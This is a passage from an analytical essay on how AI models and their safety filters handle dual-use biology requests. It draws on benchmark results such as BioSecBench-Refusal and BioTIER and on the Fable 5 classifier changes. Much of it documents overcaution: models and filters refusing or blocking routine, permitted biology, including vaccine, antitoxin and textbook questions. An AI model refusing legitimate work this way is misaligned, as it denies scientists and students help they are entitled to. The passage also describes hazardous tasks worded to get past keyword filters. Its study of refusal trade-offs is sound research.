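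If the extra chance is one in a billion, H falls to about 350 times B, and the system should use the filter. At one in 100 billion, H is only 3.5 times B, and the system should answer everything. These probabilities are invented, but no experiment can show which is closest to the truth. The 2025 laboratory trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of novices' odds of success.

Not knowing H is a serious problem for the cost rule, but the rule is still useful because a developer only needs to know roughly where H lies. With the first version of the filter, the same decision is best whether H is 300 times B or 100,000 times B. A developer who cannot narrow H down even that far will have to rely on judgement, but can still state its assumptions. Blocking almost all biology, as Anthropic did when it released Fable 5, makes sense if H is extremely large or the classifier misses too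 much, and is wasteful otherwise.

The calculation above also assumed that a refusal only wastes legitimate users' time. Some of these users are developing vaccines and treatments, so answering them could save lives. A calculation that includes unlikely catastrophes should include this benefit too, even if it is unlikely. In the example, there are about 10,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If answering a legitimate request were one ten-thousandth as likely to save a life as answering a malicious one was to end a life, the expected numbers of lives saved and lost would be equal. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar imbalance in computer security, where many legitimate users each gain a little and a few capable attackers cause most of the harm.

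### Whether any learned boundary can work

Legitimate and harmful requests in dual-use biology can have the same wording. This overlap is the best argument for the strong conclusion that no boundary learned from text can work in this field. Wybitul argues that without trustworthy information about the user, safety systems sometimes make arbitrary choices that both refuse legitimate requests and allow harmful ones. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models have no efficient prompt filter, though this does not show that every filter is useless.

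The strong conclusion is wrong about requests that almost nobody has a legitimate reason to send, such as a request for complete instructions for making a deadly, transmissible virus. If most senders are only curious, r(x) could be low, but B is tiny and the threshold is even lower than r(x), so the system should refuse.

It is also wrong about ordinary textbook questions. The answers give almost no uplift, so H is close to zero and the system can answer everyone.

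The text of a request is not enough to decide whether to answer it when many legitimate people need the answer and it would also give a malicious person substantial uplift. A request for help with a failed experiment on a dangerous virus could be an example. If 990 researchers and ten attackers send the same text, a system that sees only the text must either fail the researchers or help the attackers. A general answer reduces both problems only if the researchers don't need the dangerous details.

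A developer can still make a reasoned decision about such requests. Linder and colleagues start from the premise that nobody can reliably deduce a person's intent from a request alone. They had cybersecurity experts ignore any stated purpose and rate requests on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would complete
- how much damage the attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
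- how much the answer would help defenders
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

The first three help to estimate H, while expertise and help to defenders are relevant to B. How often legitimate users make a request gives some indication of r(x), because a request they rarely make is more likely to come from someone else. The framework does not set the threshold, which depends on how much risk an organization will accept. Its ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. Virologists could rate biology requests in the same way, and they probably know better than a developer which questions come up in routine laboratory work.

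Any estimate of r(x) can also go out of date, because people who know something about a classifier may change what they submit (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, *Strategic Classification*, 2015).

### Information from outside the text

More examples reduce the uncertainty caused by limited data, but not the uncertainty caused by overlap between classes. *JUCAL* (2026) calls the first kind epistemic and the second aleatoric. It notes that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only while the classifier's inputs stay the same, so measuring something else about each case can reduce it.

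If H is 50 times B in the example of 990 researchers and ten attackers, and B counts as 1, the loss is 10 × 50 = 500 from answering everyone and 990 from refusing everyone, so the system should answer everyone. But if the system could reliably check one attribute of each sender, and 899 researchers and one attacker had it, the system could answer that group and refuse the remaining 91 researchers and nine attackers. The loss would be 50 from the first group and 91 from the second, for a total of 141 instead of 500. The system still could not identify the attackers, and it would make 92 mistakes instead of ten, but those mistakes would do much less harm in total.

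A fact used to distinguish legitimate users from malicious ones has to be hard to fake. This rules out what users type about themselves, since Wybitul notes that malicious users can easily invent it. Verified access is an attempt to supply more reliable facts.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap on one feature but separate completely when a second is added. However, a classifier with more features usually needs more training examples. A developer that knew where its users worked would still have to find out how well this predicted their intentions, and it would have very few confirmed attackers to learn from.

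## Filters that react to wording and miss the biology

Classifiers get some requests wrong that a biologist could easily judge by reading them carefully. Overlap between harmless and dangerous work can't explain these errors, so better training should be able to remove them. Many seem to occur because the classifier has learned which words tend to accompany danger, and it classifies a request by those words instead of by what the work would produce. It then blocks harmless work that uses the words and passes dangerous work that does not.

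### How one shortcut causes both errors

Suppose that a developer chooses its training examples carelessly, so that nearly all the harmful requests mention pathogens or toxins and nearly all the harmless ones are about something else. A classifier can do well on these examples by learning the vocabulary and nothing more. It goes wrong when a request breaks the pattern:

| | Alarming words | Ordinary words |
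|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correctly blocked | Answered (leakage) |
| Harmless request | Blocked (over-refusal) | Correctly answered |

Suppose alarming words appear in 90% of the harmful examples and 5% of the harmless ones. A classifier that blocks every request containing those words would seem to work well. At a virology institute, the same words might appear in 80% of the harmless requests but only 40% of the harmful ones, since harmful requests are not always blunt. The same classifier would then block harmless requests at twice the rate of harmful ones.

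Moving the threshold doesn't help, because the classifier would still be judging by vocabulary. It needs training examples in which the wording doesn't match the danger. Developers can use Anthropic's list of permitted topics to generate harmless requests with alarming words. Harmful requests in ordinary words are harder to get, because it takes an expert to write or even recognize them. Marshall (2026), who introduced a set of biology test material called BioTIER, attributes both kinds of failure to safeguards that do not single out the most dangerous information.

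In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one alarming but unrelated word to requests that eight fairly small, freely downloadable models had been answering. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also took 20 harmless requests that one of the models almost never refused and added the words it reacted to most strongly. The model refused 37 percentage points more often than when they added neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, it treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

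That experiment was not about biology, and commercial systems may be less sensitive. But the models in the cyber defence competition also refused legitimate requests almost three times as often when the requests contained words associated with attacks.

### A toxin and an antitoxin

BioSecBench-Refusal, a set of tests for AI systems that do biological research, comes with a published pair of example tasks, one about a toxin and the other about an antitoxin, which is a substance that stops a toxin from working. Someone has to understand how a toxin acts on the body whether they want to neutralize it or make it, so the two requests will share much of their technical language. The antitoxin request may even sound more dangerous, because a researcher with nothing to hide has no reason to avoid the toxin's name.

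A biologist can tell the tasks apart by working out that one would produce a poison and the other an antitoxin that protects people. A filter that blocks every mention of toxins will also stop the antitoxin project, and a filter that relies on how alarming a request sounds could block the antitoxin and allow the poison.

This pair is not a case of overlap, because the system has enough information to tell the two tasks apart. The antitoxin request still carries some risk, since work on a remedy can also yield knowledge about the poison, as it did with the snake venom behind the blood pressure drug captopril. Answering it is reasonable because the benefit is large and the extra help to a poisoner is probably small.

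### Routine research and concealed hazards

BioSecBench-Refusal, a benchmark from the companies LatchBio and American Wetware, appeared in July 2026. It tests agents, which are AI models that can open files, run programs and work through a task in several steps. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 experts in fields such as virology, immunology and plant biology wrote the 107 tasks. They adapted 61 routine tasks from published research, and the other 46 are fictional "red-team" tasks that look like real research but conceal a hazard.

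LatchBio tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with the software that lets it act as an agent. Each configuration attempted every task three times, for a total of 183 attempts at routine work and 138 at concealed hazards per configuration. An ideal system would refuse all of the concealed hazards and none of the routine work.

Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed hazards. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most in both groups. Nearly every configuration refused routine work more often than the hazards. A system that refused tasks at random would have refused about the same share of each group, so most configurations did worse than chance at telling the two apart on this test.

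The gap between routine work and the hazards was wider for more dangerous organisms. The experts had given each task a biosafety level, which rates from 1 to 4 how strictly a laboratory must contain the organism. The gap grew with each step from level 1 to level 3, but there were too few tasks at level 4 to tell whether the pattern continues. Scientists working on serious diseases therefore met the most unnecessary refusals.

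Configurations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazards, with a correlation of 0.91. LatchBio concludes that the surface text alone triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone does not prove this, because systems that are fairly good at spotting hazards but differ in strictness could also produce it. For example, three systems that refused 10%, 30% and 50% of routine tasks and 50%, 70% and 90% of hazards, respectively, would have a perfect correlation. The 16 configurations also share some models and providers, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

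The pattern of refusals makes LatchBio's explanation more convincing. The routine tasks were generally rich in words such as "pathogen", while the experts had kept the most obvious warning words out of the hazardous tasks. The routine tasks drew more refusals, as one would expect if the systems judged the vocabulary, whereas judging the biology should have led them to refuse more of the hazardous tasks.

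### The filter acts before the model

Most of these refusals came from providers' filters rather than the models themselves. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, the provider's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused another 4%.

The filter often stopped a task before the model began reasoning about it. At that stage a system can judge little besides the wording, whereas an agent that has started work can examine the data and consider where the project is heading. Blocking early is fast, takes little compute, and prevents a capable model from handling dangerous material at all, but it makes no use of the model's knowledge of biology.

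*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which gave 19 models a set of protein design tasks, suggests the same mechanism. Anthropic's models cited safety policy as the reason for 99.8% of their outright refusals. Weidener and colleagues interpret this as a small set of standard replies attached to Anthropic's service, rather than the model judging each case.

Even without the filters, the models might not have judged the tasks well. LatchBio ran a second version of the test that asked each agent whether a task should be accepted instead of asking it to do the work, which gave the agents a reason to look for danger. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards (20 to 27 of 138 attempts), compared with 13% (18 attempts) in the first version.

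This small gain came with more refusals of harmless work. In one configuration, GPT-5.5 itself refused 20% of the routine tasks when asked to judge them, up from 4% when simply asked to do the work. The filter blocked another 40% before they reached the model, so the model refused a third of the routine tasks it saw. Telling a model to watch for danger seems to have made it more likely to refuse tasks in general and only slightly better at finding hazards. LatchBio calls the estimates preliminary because the filters left so few decisions for the models to make.

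### How much the result proves

The experts picked routine tasks that resemble dangerous work and wrote hazards to resist screening by surface text, so wording is misleading more often in the benchmark than in real traffic. This makes the benchmark good at revealing whether a filter relies on wording, but its rates are not estimates of how often filters fail in ordinary use.

Real malicious users may also be blunter than 14 experts trying to defeat a filter. Weidener and colleagues included 15 prompts that openly asked for something harmful, and eight of the 19 models they tested refused these at least 95% of the time. A filter that recognizes only open requests still stops people who do not know how to ask more subtly, who may be a large share of those who would try. It protects much less against trained biologists.

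Some refusals of routine tasks may also have been deliberate. The benchmark's routine tasks were not meant to be perfectly safe, and a provider with a wide safety margin may have meant to block many of them, in which case those refusals would not count as over-refusal. A wide margin does not excuse the missed hazards, though. A provider that accepts many blocked experiments for the sake of safety would expect to catch more of the dangerous ones.

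Experts designed the hazard tasks to be dangerous, but no one measured how much uplift an answer would have given. Some of the tasks that the agents completed might have helped an attacker very little. Outsiders cannot easily check, because access to the full set is restricted and only the toxin and antitoxin examples are public. The restriction is sensible, since publishing the tasks would give away too much, but readers have to trust that the tasks were labeled correctly.

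The companies involved in the benchmark also have commercial interests. LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity* advertises benchmarks, audits and adversarial testing to AI developers, who are more likely to buy these if existing safeguards look weak. In *What drop-shipping pixel art taught me about curing all diseases*, American Wetware seeks partners who want to "ship bioproducts", so unnecessary refusals get in the way of its own business. Patrick Boyle, who works there and helped with the benchmark, describes his daily experience of using leading models for bioengineering as "one of frustration". These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but they are a reason to want someone else to repeat them with different tasks.

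### Recognizing a name

Weidener and colleagues, who also work for a company, tested the systems differently. Their main benchmark has 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set give the same task for three different proteins: one from a database of ordinary human drug targets, one from a more dangerous organism, and one from an organism or toxin under the strictest controls. If refusals differ within a set, the protein's identity is the likely reason.

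Refusals did rise with the risk category, so the systems were responding to something more specific than the style of a request. Weidener and colleagues score each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the ordinary proteins from its rate on the most strictly controlled ones. A perfect score is 1, and a model that refuses both equally gets 0. Grok 4.20, an earlier version of Grok, scored highest at 0.787 although six models refused more often overall, so a model can be selective without being especially strict.

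Even the most strictly controlled prompts describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which a developer of treatments might want. A model that refuses it gains points on this benchmark. BioSecBench-Refusal treats the antitoxin task as routine and counts a refusal as an error, so the two benchmarks would give opposite marks for much the same behaviour.

Weidener and colleagues used database entries to assign their categories, so a program that looked up each protein in those databases would get a perfect score on their test. A high score is evidence that a model can detect dangerous names, which is useful, but not that it can identify what the work is for. The government's lists of dangerous agents have the same limitation.

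Some models may refuse questions simply because they are about biology. In *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026), two small models refused 83% and 87% of harmless biology questions, and 95% of questions close to dangerous subjects. A third did better, refusing 30% of the harmless questions and 91% of those close to dangerous subjects. This evidence is weak because DeLeeuw built the test over a hackathon weekend, the five models were all tiny by commercial standards, and only 23 of the 75 questions were harmless biology. He also suspects that some models respond to whether a subject is illegal or taboo rather than biologically dangerous, but the comparisons behind this suspicion rest on three or four questions each.

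### A filter trained on protein requests

If poor training is the problem, a filter trained on the right subject should do better than a general one. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for protein design. They took a language model trained on biomedical papers and trained it further on labelled requests, some for toxins and some for ordinary proteins.

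Of 300 harmless protein requests, the specialized filter wrongly blocked 3 (1.0%), while a general-purpose safety filter blocked 34 (11.3%). The specialized filter also caught 98.9% of requests for toxins it had not seen in training. It is a small model that would add little to the cost of running a chatbot. These results contradict the view that a filter can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

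The filter still depended partly on how people described their aims. When the researchers reworded the stated purpose of the harmful requests, detection fell to 92.0%, so the filter went from missing about one in 90 of them to about one in 12. A drop of that size suggests that it had learned a good deal about the biology but also something about the phrasing.

The false-alarm figure also leaves out the hardest cases, because the harmless requests in the test all concerned non-toxic proteins. A filter that blocked anything about toxins could do very well on those requests, but it would also block every request from researchers working on an antitoxin. Whether this filter does so would have to be tested on legitimate toxin research. The result therefore supports training on specific subjects, but it doesn't show whether such training teaches a filter to recognize a request's purpose or only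 its subject.

### Letting the model read the task

The best result so far on BioSecBench-Refusal came from a system that relies less on filters. In September 2026, LatchBio reported that, of the models it tested, only a newer version of Grok 4.6 scored above 50% both at refusing concealed hazards and at completing routine tasks. According to xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), Grok on average refused 59.2% of the hazards and completed 64.8% of the routine tasks.

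A system that refused 59.2% of all tasks at random would complete only 40.8% of the routine ones, and Grok's completion rate was 24 points higher. Grok performed about equally well across biosafety levels, whereas the earlier systems refused harmless work more often as the organisms became more dangerous.

Nearly all of Grok's refusals came from the model itself. LatchBio found that these refusals depended on what a project would produce. Grok helped with tasks that aimed to neutralize a toxin and declined tasks that aimed to redesign one. It made a similar distinction in work on viruses. LatchBio also reports no mistaken refusals on its other biology tests, some of which had caused problems for models with stricter filters.

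This weakens the case that strictness and usefulness must always trade off. It also suggests that the July results, in which asking models to judge a task helped only slightly, reflected the models of the time more than a limit on what reasoning can do. But the version LatchBio praised had replaced earlier ones that scored worse on the same benchmark, and a developer can raise a model's score without improving it as much on new tasks. xAI also has an interest in publicizing the result. New tasks from an independent group would be a better test.

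Grok was also unreliable. It failed to refuse about four in ten concealed hazards and did not complete about a third of the legitimate tasks. LatchBio's combined score gives these two failures roughly equal weight, and xAI says it considers over-refusal as serious a risk as aiding misuse. Under the cost rule, a developer who thinks the possible harm is very high might reasonably choose a system that refuses more hazards, even if it scores worse on this benchmark and blocks more science.

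## What strict and loose refusal settings cost

Developers can make a system refuse more to reduce misuse, or refuse less to help scientists. A comparison of 52 models from 2026 and the history of Claude Fable 5 give some idea of the drawbacks of each choice. Anthropic blocked almost all biology on Fable 5 in June and unblocked much of it in August.

### Three tiers of biology

The comparison uses BioTIER, a set of 542 prompts for testing how AI models handle biology. As Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe, 15 experts with doctorates wrote every prompt by hand. A prompt entered the set only after three rounds of review, and only if the reviewers agreed on it. The experts sorted the prompts into three tiers according to who should get an answer:

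| Tier | Prompts | Subject matter | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of topics that could help someone cause mass harm | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical DURC | 149 | Research methods that scientists need and others could misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology and near-boundary questions | Everyone |

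A public chatbot serving ordinary users should refuse the 398 prompts in the Catastrophe Avoidance and DURC tiers ("dangerous prompts" below) and answer the 144 in Related Biology ("permitted questions"). Sixty of the permitted questions are near-boundary questions, which are harmless but closely related to dangerous material. One asks how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection, a routine question in immunology. The other 84 permitted questions cover subjects such as cell biology and genetics.

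Marshall and colleagues gave each model every prompt ten times, which produced more than 280,000 responses. Each prompt stood alone, with no follow-up and no tools, whereas Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave agents whole research tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal. Marshall and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if the provider's service reported a block. Otherwise, three small models voted on whether the response contained the substance of what the user had asked for. A partial answer counted as an answer, even if it came with warnings, but general information in place of what the user wanted counted as a refusal. For example, if a researcher asked why her experiment failed and got a textbook explanation, that would count as a refusal.

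### What the strictest models gave up

These are the results for eight of the models when Marshall and colleagues first tested them in the spring:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused | Permitted questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86% to 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98% or more |
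| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | 98% or more |

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. No open-weight model refused even half of the dangerous prompts.

The 52 models varied widely in how many dangerous prompts they answered, but much less in how many permitted questions they answered. Most answered more than 98% of the permitted questions, though a model that refuses almost nothing would also score that high. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest, answered about 14 of the 398 dangerous prompts and refused about 34 of the 144 permitted questions.

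Those wrong refusals clustered among the 60 near-boundary questions. If all 34 were there, Sonnet 4.6 refused more than half of those questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a summary by the group that built the test, finds the clustering fairly reassuring because it suggests that strict models misjudge questions close to the boundary rather than block biology as a whole. That should reassure a botanist, but a virologist or an epidemiologist works near the boundary every day and may face a wrong-refusal rate closer to one in two than to the average of about one in four.

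Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were also more likely than the others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. A boundary based on uplift would treat the two kinds of question differently.

Refusing the last few dangerous prompts seems to have meant refusing even more permitted questions. Sonnet 4.6 refused about six more dangerous prompts than Opus 4.8, but also at least 14 more permitted questions. Grok 4.20 refused four fifths of the dangerous prompts and still answered at least 95% of the permitted questions. So a developer may be able to refuse most dangerous prompts with few wrong refusals, which would rise sharply only as it approaches 100%. But all eight models that refused more than 90% of the dangerous prompts came from Anthropic, so the rise could be due to the way Anthropic trains its models and classifiers. If so, another company might be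 able to match their strictness with fewer wrong refusals.

### How to read the scores

A reasonable developer might choose to give some of the answers that BioTIER counts as failures. In one published prompt from the DURC tier, a researcher asks for help rewriting a proposal that her biosafety committee flagged. BioTIER's policy is to refuse her unless the provider has verified who she is, but another developer could decide that the risk of helping is small. A model that refused all 249 catastrophe prompts and answered all 149 DURC prompts would score 63%, not far below GPT-5.5. A much more dangerous model, which refused all the DURC prompts but answered two fifths of the catastrophe prompts, would score about 75%. The overall percentage is therefore a poor guide to how a model in the middle of the range treats the worst requests.

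The graders also checked only whether a response contained the requested information, not whether it was accurate or would have helped anyone. Marshall and colleagues therefore describe the result as an upper bound on access to information, not a measure of uplift. A weak model that answers everything could mislead an attacker as often as it helps. The scores may also overstate how reliably the strict models refuse, because nobody tried to trick them, question them in other languages or draw an answer out over a long conversation.

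Several AI companies helped fund SecureBio's development of BioTIER, but they had no part in writing the prompts or analysing the results. Developers can get access to the prompts to test their own models, so a later improvement could partly reflect training on the test. Marshall and colleagues held back some prompts to detect this.

### Large changes within weeks

On 2 July, only weeks after the first run, the team repeated the test on four leading models with the same prompts and grading.

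| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Dangerous prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

None of the four moved by more than about two percentage points on the permitted questions, which is roughly three questions.

Gemini's improvement is the best evidence in BioTIER against a fixed trade-off between safety and usefulness. The model itself wrote all its refusals in the first run, but in July nearly all of them were blocks by Google's service, so Google had evidently added or switched on a separate filter. The filter stopped about 110 additional dangerous prompts, with almost no effect on people who ask about harmless biology.

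It probably did hinder working virologists, but BioTIER could not measure that. More than a third of the dangerous prompts are in the DURC tier, and the new refusals were spread broadly across the themes. If they were spread evenly across both tiers, about 40 of them were for research questions that a verified scientist ought to be able to ask. BioTIER counts those refusals as correct because Gemini had no information about who was asking.

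GPT-5.5 and Grok moved in the opposite direction with no visible gain, because they already answered nearly all the permitted questions. OpenAI and xAI may have loosened their settings to help scientists with questions in the DURC tier, or the change may have been a side effect of something else. Either way, a laboratory that chose one of these models in May for how it handled biology would have been using a noticeably different system under the same name by July.

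### A theme that most models missed

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 refused more of the dangerous prompts than any other models. Between 42% and 45% of the dangerous prompts they did answer belonged to a single theme in the Catastrophe Avoidance tier. Marshall and colleagues don't name the theme, for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it.

These misses were concentrated in one theme, not scattered at random as might be expected from a model that refuses 95% of dangerous prompts. The developers may not have thought of the theme when they wrote their policies, so their training examples did not cover it. Or they may have considered it and judged it less dangerous than SecureBio's experts did, in which case the answers would not count as leakage under the developers' own policies.

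If developers overlooked the theme, adding it to the policy and retraining would probably burden harmless users much less than lowering a classifier's threshold. The finding shows that strict models are not safe across the board, but a large part of the remaining leakage may have one cause that developers can fix.

### Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked

Comparing different models gives only a rough measure of the downsides of strict refusal settings, because the models also differ in many other ways. Anthropic moved the refusal boundary on a single model during the summer of 2026, which allows a cleaner comparison, although outsiders measured only part of the effect.

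When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". The biology classifier was not yet precise enough to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, so Anthropic blocked nearly the whole subject. Anthropic later said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months from everyone, including the many users who never ask about biology.

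When Fable 5 blocked a question in one of Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered it as a fallback. Developers who connected to Fable 5 directly got only a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback themselves. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this affected organisations that tried to test the model. Vals AI, one of these testers, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, an exam of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. Its score fell to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th, when each block counted as a wrong answer.

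The difference between those two scores measures how much a fallback helps. Opus 4.8 could answer most of the blocked exam questions, so a student would hardly have noticed the switch. With a fallback, a wide safety margin does much less harm to harmless users, because they lose only the difference between the two models.

That difference is probably larger in long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests models on extended tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, while the pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets contained different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. The fallback also provides less protection than a refusal, since a malicious user still gets an answer unless Opus 4.8 refuses too.

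*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small independent test that gives a better idea of where the June boundary lay. The test used 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked 43 of them (36%), and Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
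| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The testers note that the classifier blocked four more questions in high-school biology than in virology, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The test is better evidence that the classifier blocked biology whether or not it had anything to do with disease. In this test, the user received an error message instead of an answer from the fallback model, and the testers warn that one such error can halt a larger job in which several agents work together.

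Most of these blocks fell within the safety margin, so they would not count as over-refusal in the strict sense. Anthropic calls them false positives, which is fair to the users, but the term then covers both a classifier's mistakes and a company's decisions. A student whose question about giraffes is blocked cannot tell which of the two was the reason.

### The August update

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples.

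In Anthropic's own tests, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now explain laboratory results to patients, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give clinicians more help. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked, and requests about them now go to Opus 5. If almost all biology requests fell back in June and people still ask the same mix of questions, roughly one in seven biology requests still falls back.

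The announcement gives no miss rate, so the 85% reduction doesn't show whether the update let more harmful requests through. Suppose Fable 5 used to pass 1,000 biology requests a day to the weaker model, 40 of them from people with a harmful purpose, and now passes on 150. If those 150 include all 40 harmful requests, the update made the system far more useful and no less safe. If they include only 20, then 20 harmful requests a day now reach the stronger model. The reduction is 85% in both cases. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but "generally" could describe a wide range of miss rates. There are good reasons not to publish which topics a classifier misses, but an overall miss rate, measured on a described set of test requests, would help attackers much less. It would also let outsiders judge whether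 the new classifier is more accurate or just less strict.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that blocking and switching also apply to the next model, Fable 5.1. Safeguards have become stricter on the cheaper Opus line too. When Claude Opus 5.5 flags a conversation, the user sees a notice that the model is more capable and "has stronger safeguards as a result". A scientist who relies on a fallback model may therefore find each new generation of it more restricted.

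### What users lose

That notice appears in Constantinides and Quick (2026), *Asking open models about molecular biology*, a comparison by two researchers who say AI models often refuse to answer their ordinary biology questions. In clinical metagenomics, a laboratory sequences all the genetic material in a patient's sample to find out what is infecting the patient. The researchers asked for a literature review on how a soap-like plant compound helps remove the patient's own cells from the sample.

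Opus 5.5 refused a harmless question about diagnosing infections on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it. Quick, an expert in the subject who had written the question, graded the answers. Opus 5 got 75%, and the open-weight models got between 60% and 85%. The two grades of 85% went to open-weight models at their maximum effort setting, and none of them beat Opus 5 at the effort setting Opus 5 used. One prompt and one grader are too few to rank the models, but the test shows that such a question could still be refused in September, seven weeks after the Fable 5 update.

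Constantinides also complains that Claude's safeguards are erratic. In the same week that Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA, it discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses with him freely. Scientists cannot plan around safeguards that may stop them in the middle of an analysis, as they could with a rule that always sends virology elsewhere. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that some Fable 5 users had sessions stop mid-task while Anthropic was adjusting the classifier.

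Other complaints range from the comic to the serious:

- Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, said that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk, according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.
- In May, before Fable 5 existed, a forum user described how Claude flagged questions about a hantavirus vaccine (pell, in *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*).
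- A researcher answering the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines took the same work to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and came away asking what happens when safeguards restrict research meant to prevent disease (*When AI safety blocks vaccine research*).
- An OpenAI customer who had met refusals of routine biology for more than a year was considering cancelling his subscription (*Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*).

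People who get a good answer rarely post about it, so these stories can't show how common such refusals are. They do show that the problem occurs in models from more than one company. They also suggest that the people who lose the most are those with nobody else to ask, such as someone developing a vaccine in a laboratory with few specialists nearby.

No study seems to have measured how much research these refusals delay, so the cost rule's estimate of benefit is as much a guess as its estimate of harm.

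### The critics' case and Anthropic's reasons

The fullest statement of the case against Anthropic is *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, published by Cremieux. It appeared in June, after a US export-control order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline temporarily. The biologist argues that all technology is dual-use, so anyone who wants to restrict a new technology should have to prove that it is unusually dangerous. The biologist says Anthropic has offered vivid scenarios instead of data, and that if every new model had Fable 5's launch settings, people could not ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework.

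The complaint about data is partly right. No published laboratory trial shows that novices do better with 2026 models, and Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift is based on the company's own assessments. But the proof the biologist wants might come only after an attack, and under the cost rule, a small chance of a large enough harm can justify a refusal without it.

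That reasoning still cannot justify blocking a question about giraffes, because the answer gives no uplift to anyone. Anthropic's best defence of the June settings is practical. If the choice was between Fable 5 without biology and no Fable 5 for weeks or months, biologists lost little from the early release, since they could keep using Opus. But this defence weakens with time. It justifies a temporary margin around a classifier that is still improving, not a permanent ban on professional virology. Anthropic now addresses professional virology separately through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

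The biologist also argues that Anthropic overestimates what intelligence can do in biology, because progress depends on slow experiments with living things that reasoning cannot replace. If so, AI is less dangerous than Anthropic fears, because attackers need experiments too. But it is also less useful to science, so blocking it does less harm. The argument would support looser settings only if slow experiments held attackers back more than they held scientists back. The opposite seems more likely for drug developers, who spend years on trials to show that a treatment is safe and effective in people. An attacker would skip those trials.

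Anthropic's strongest reason for caution is that some of the people it worries about are skilled and know how to look respectable. It cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September the company announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that one case involved requests through a platform used by many life scientists, including virologists linked to civilian and military institutions. The researchers had tried to obscure the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know what they intended, so these are cases of suspicious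 use, not confirmed weapons work.

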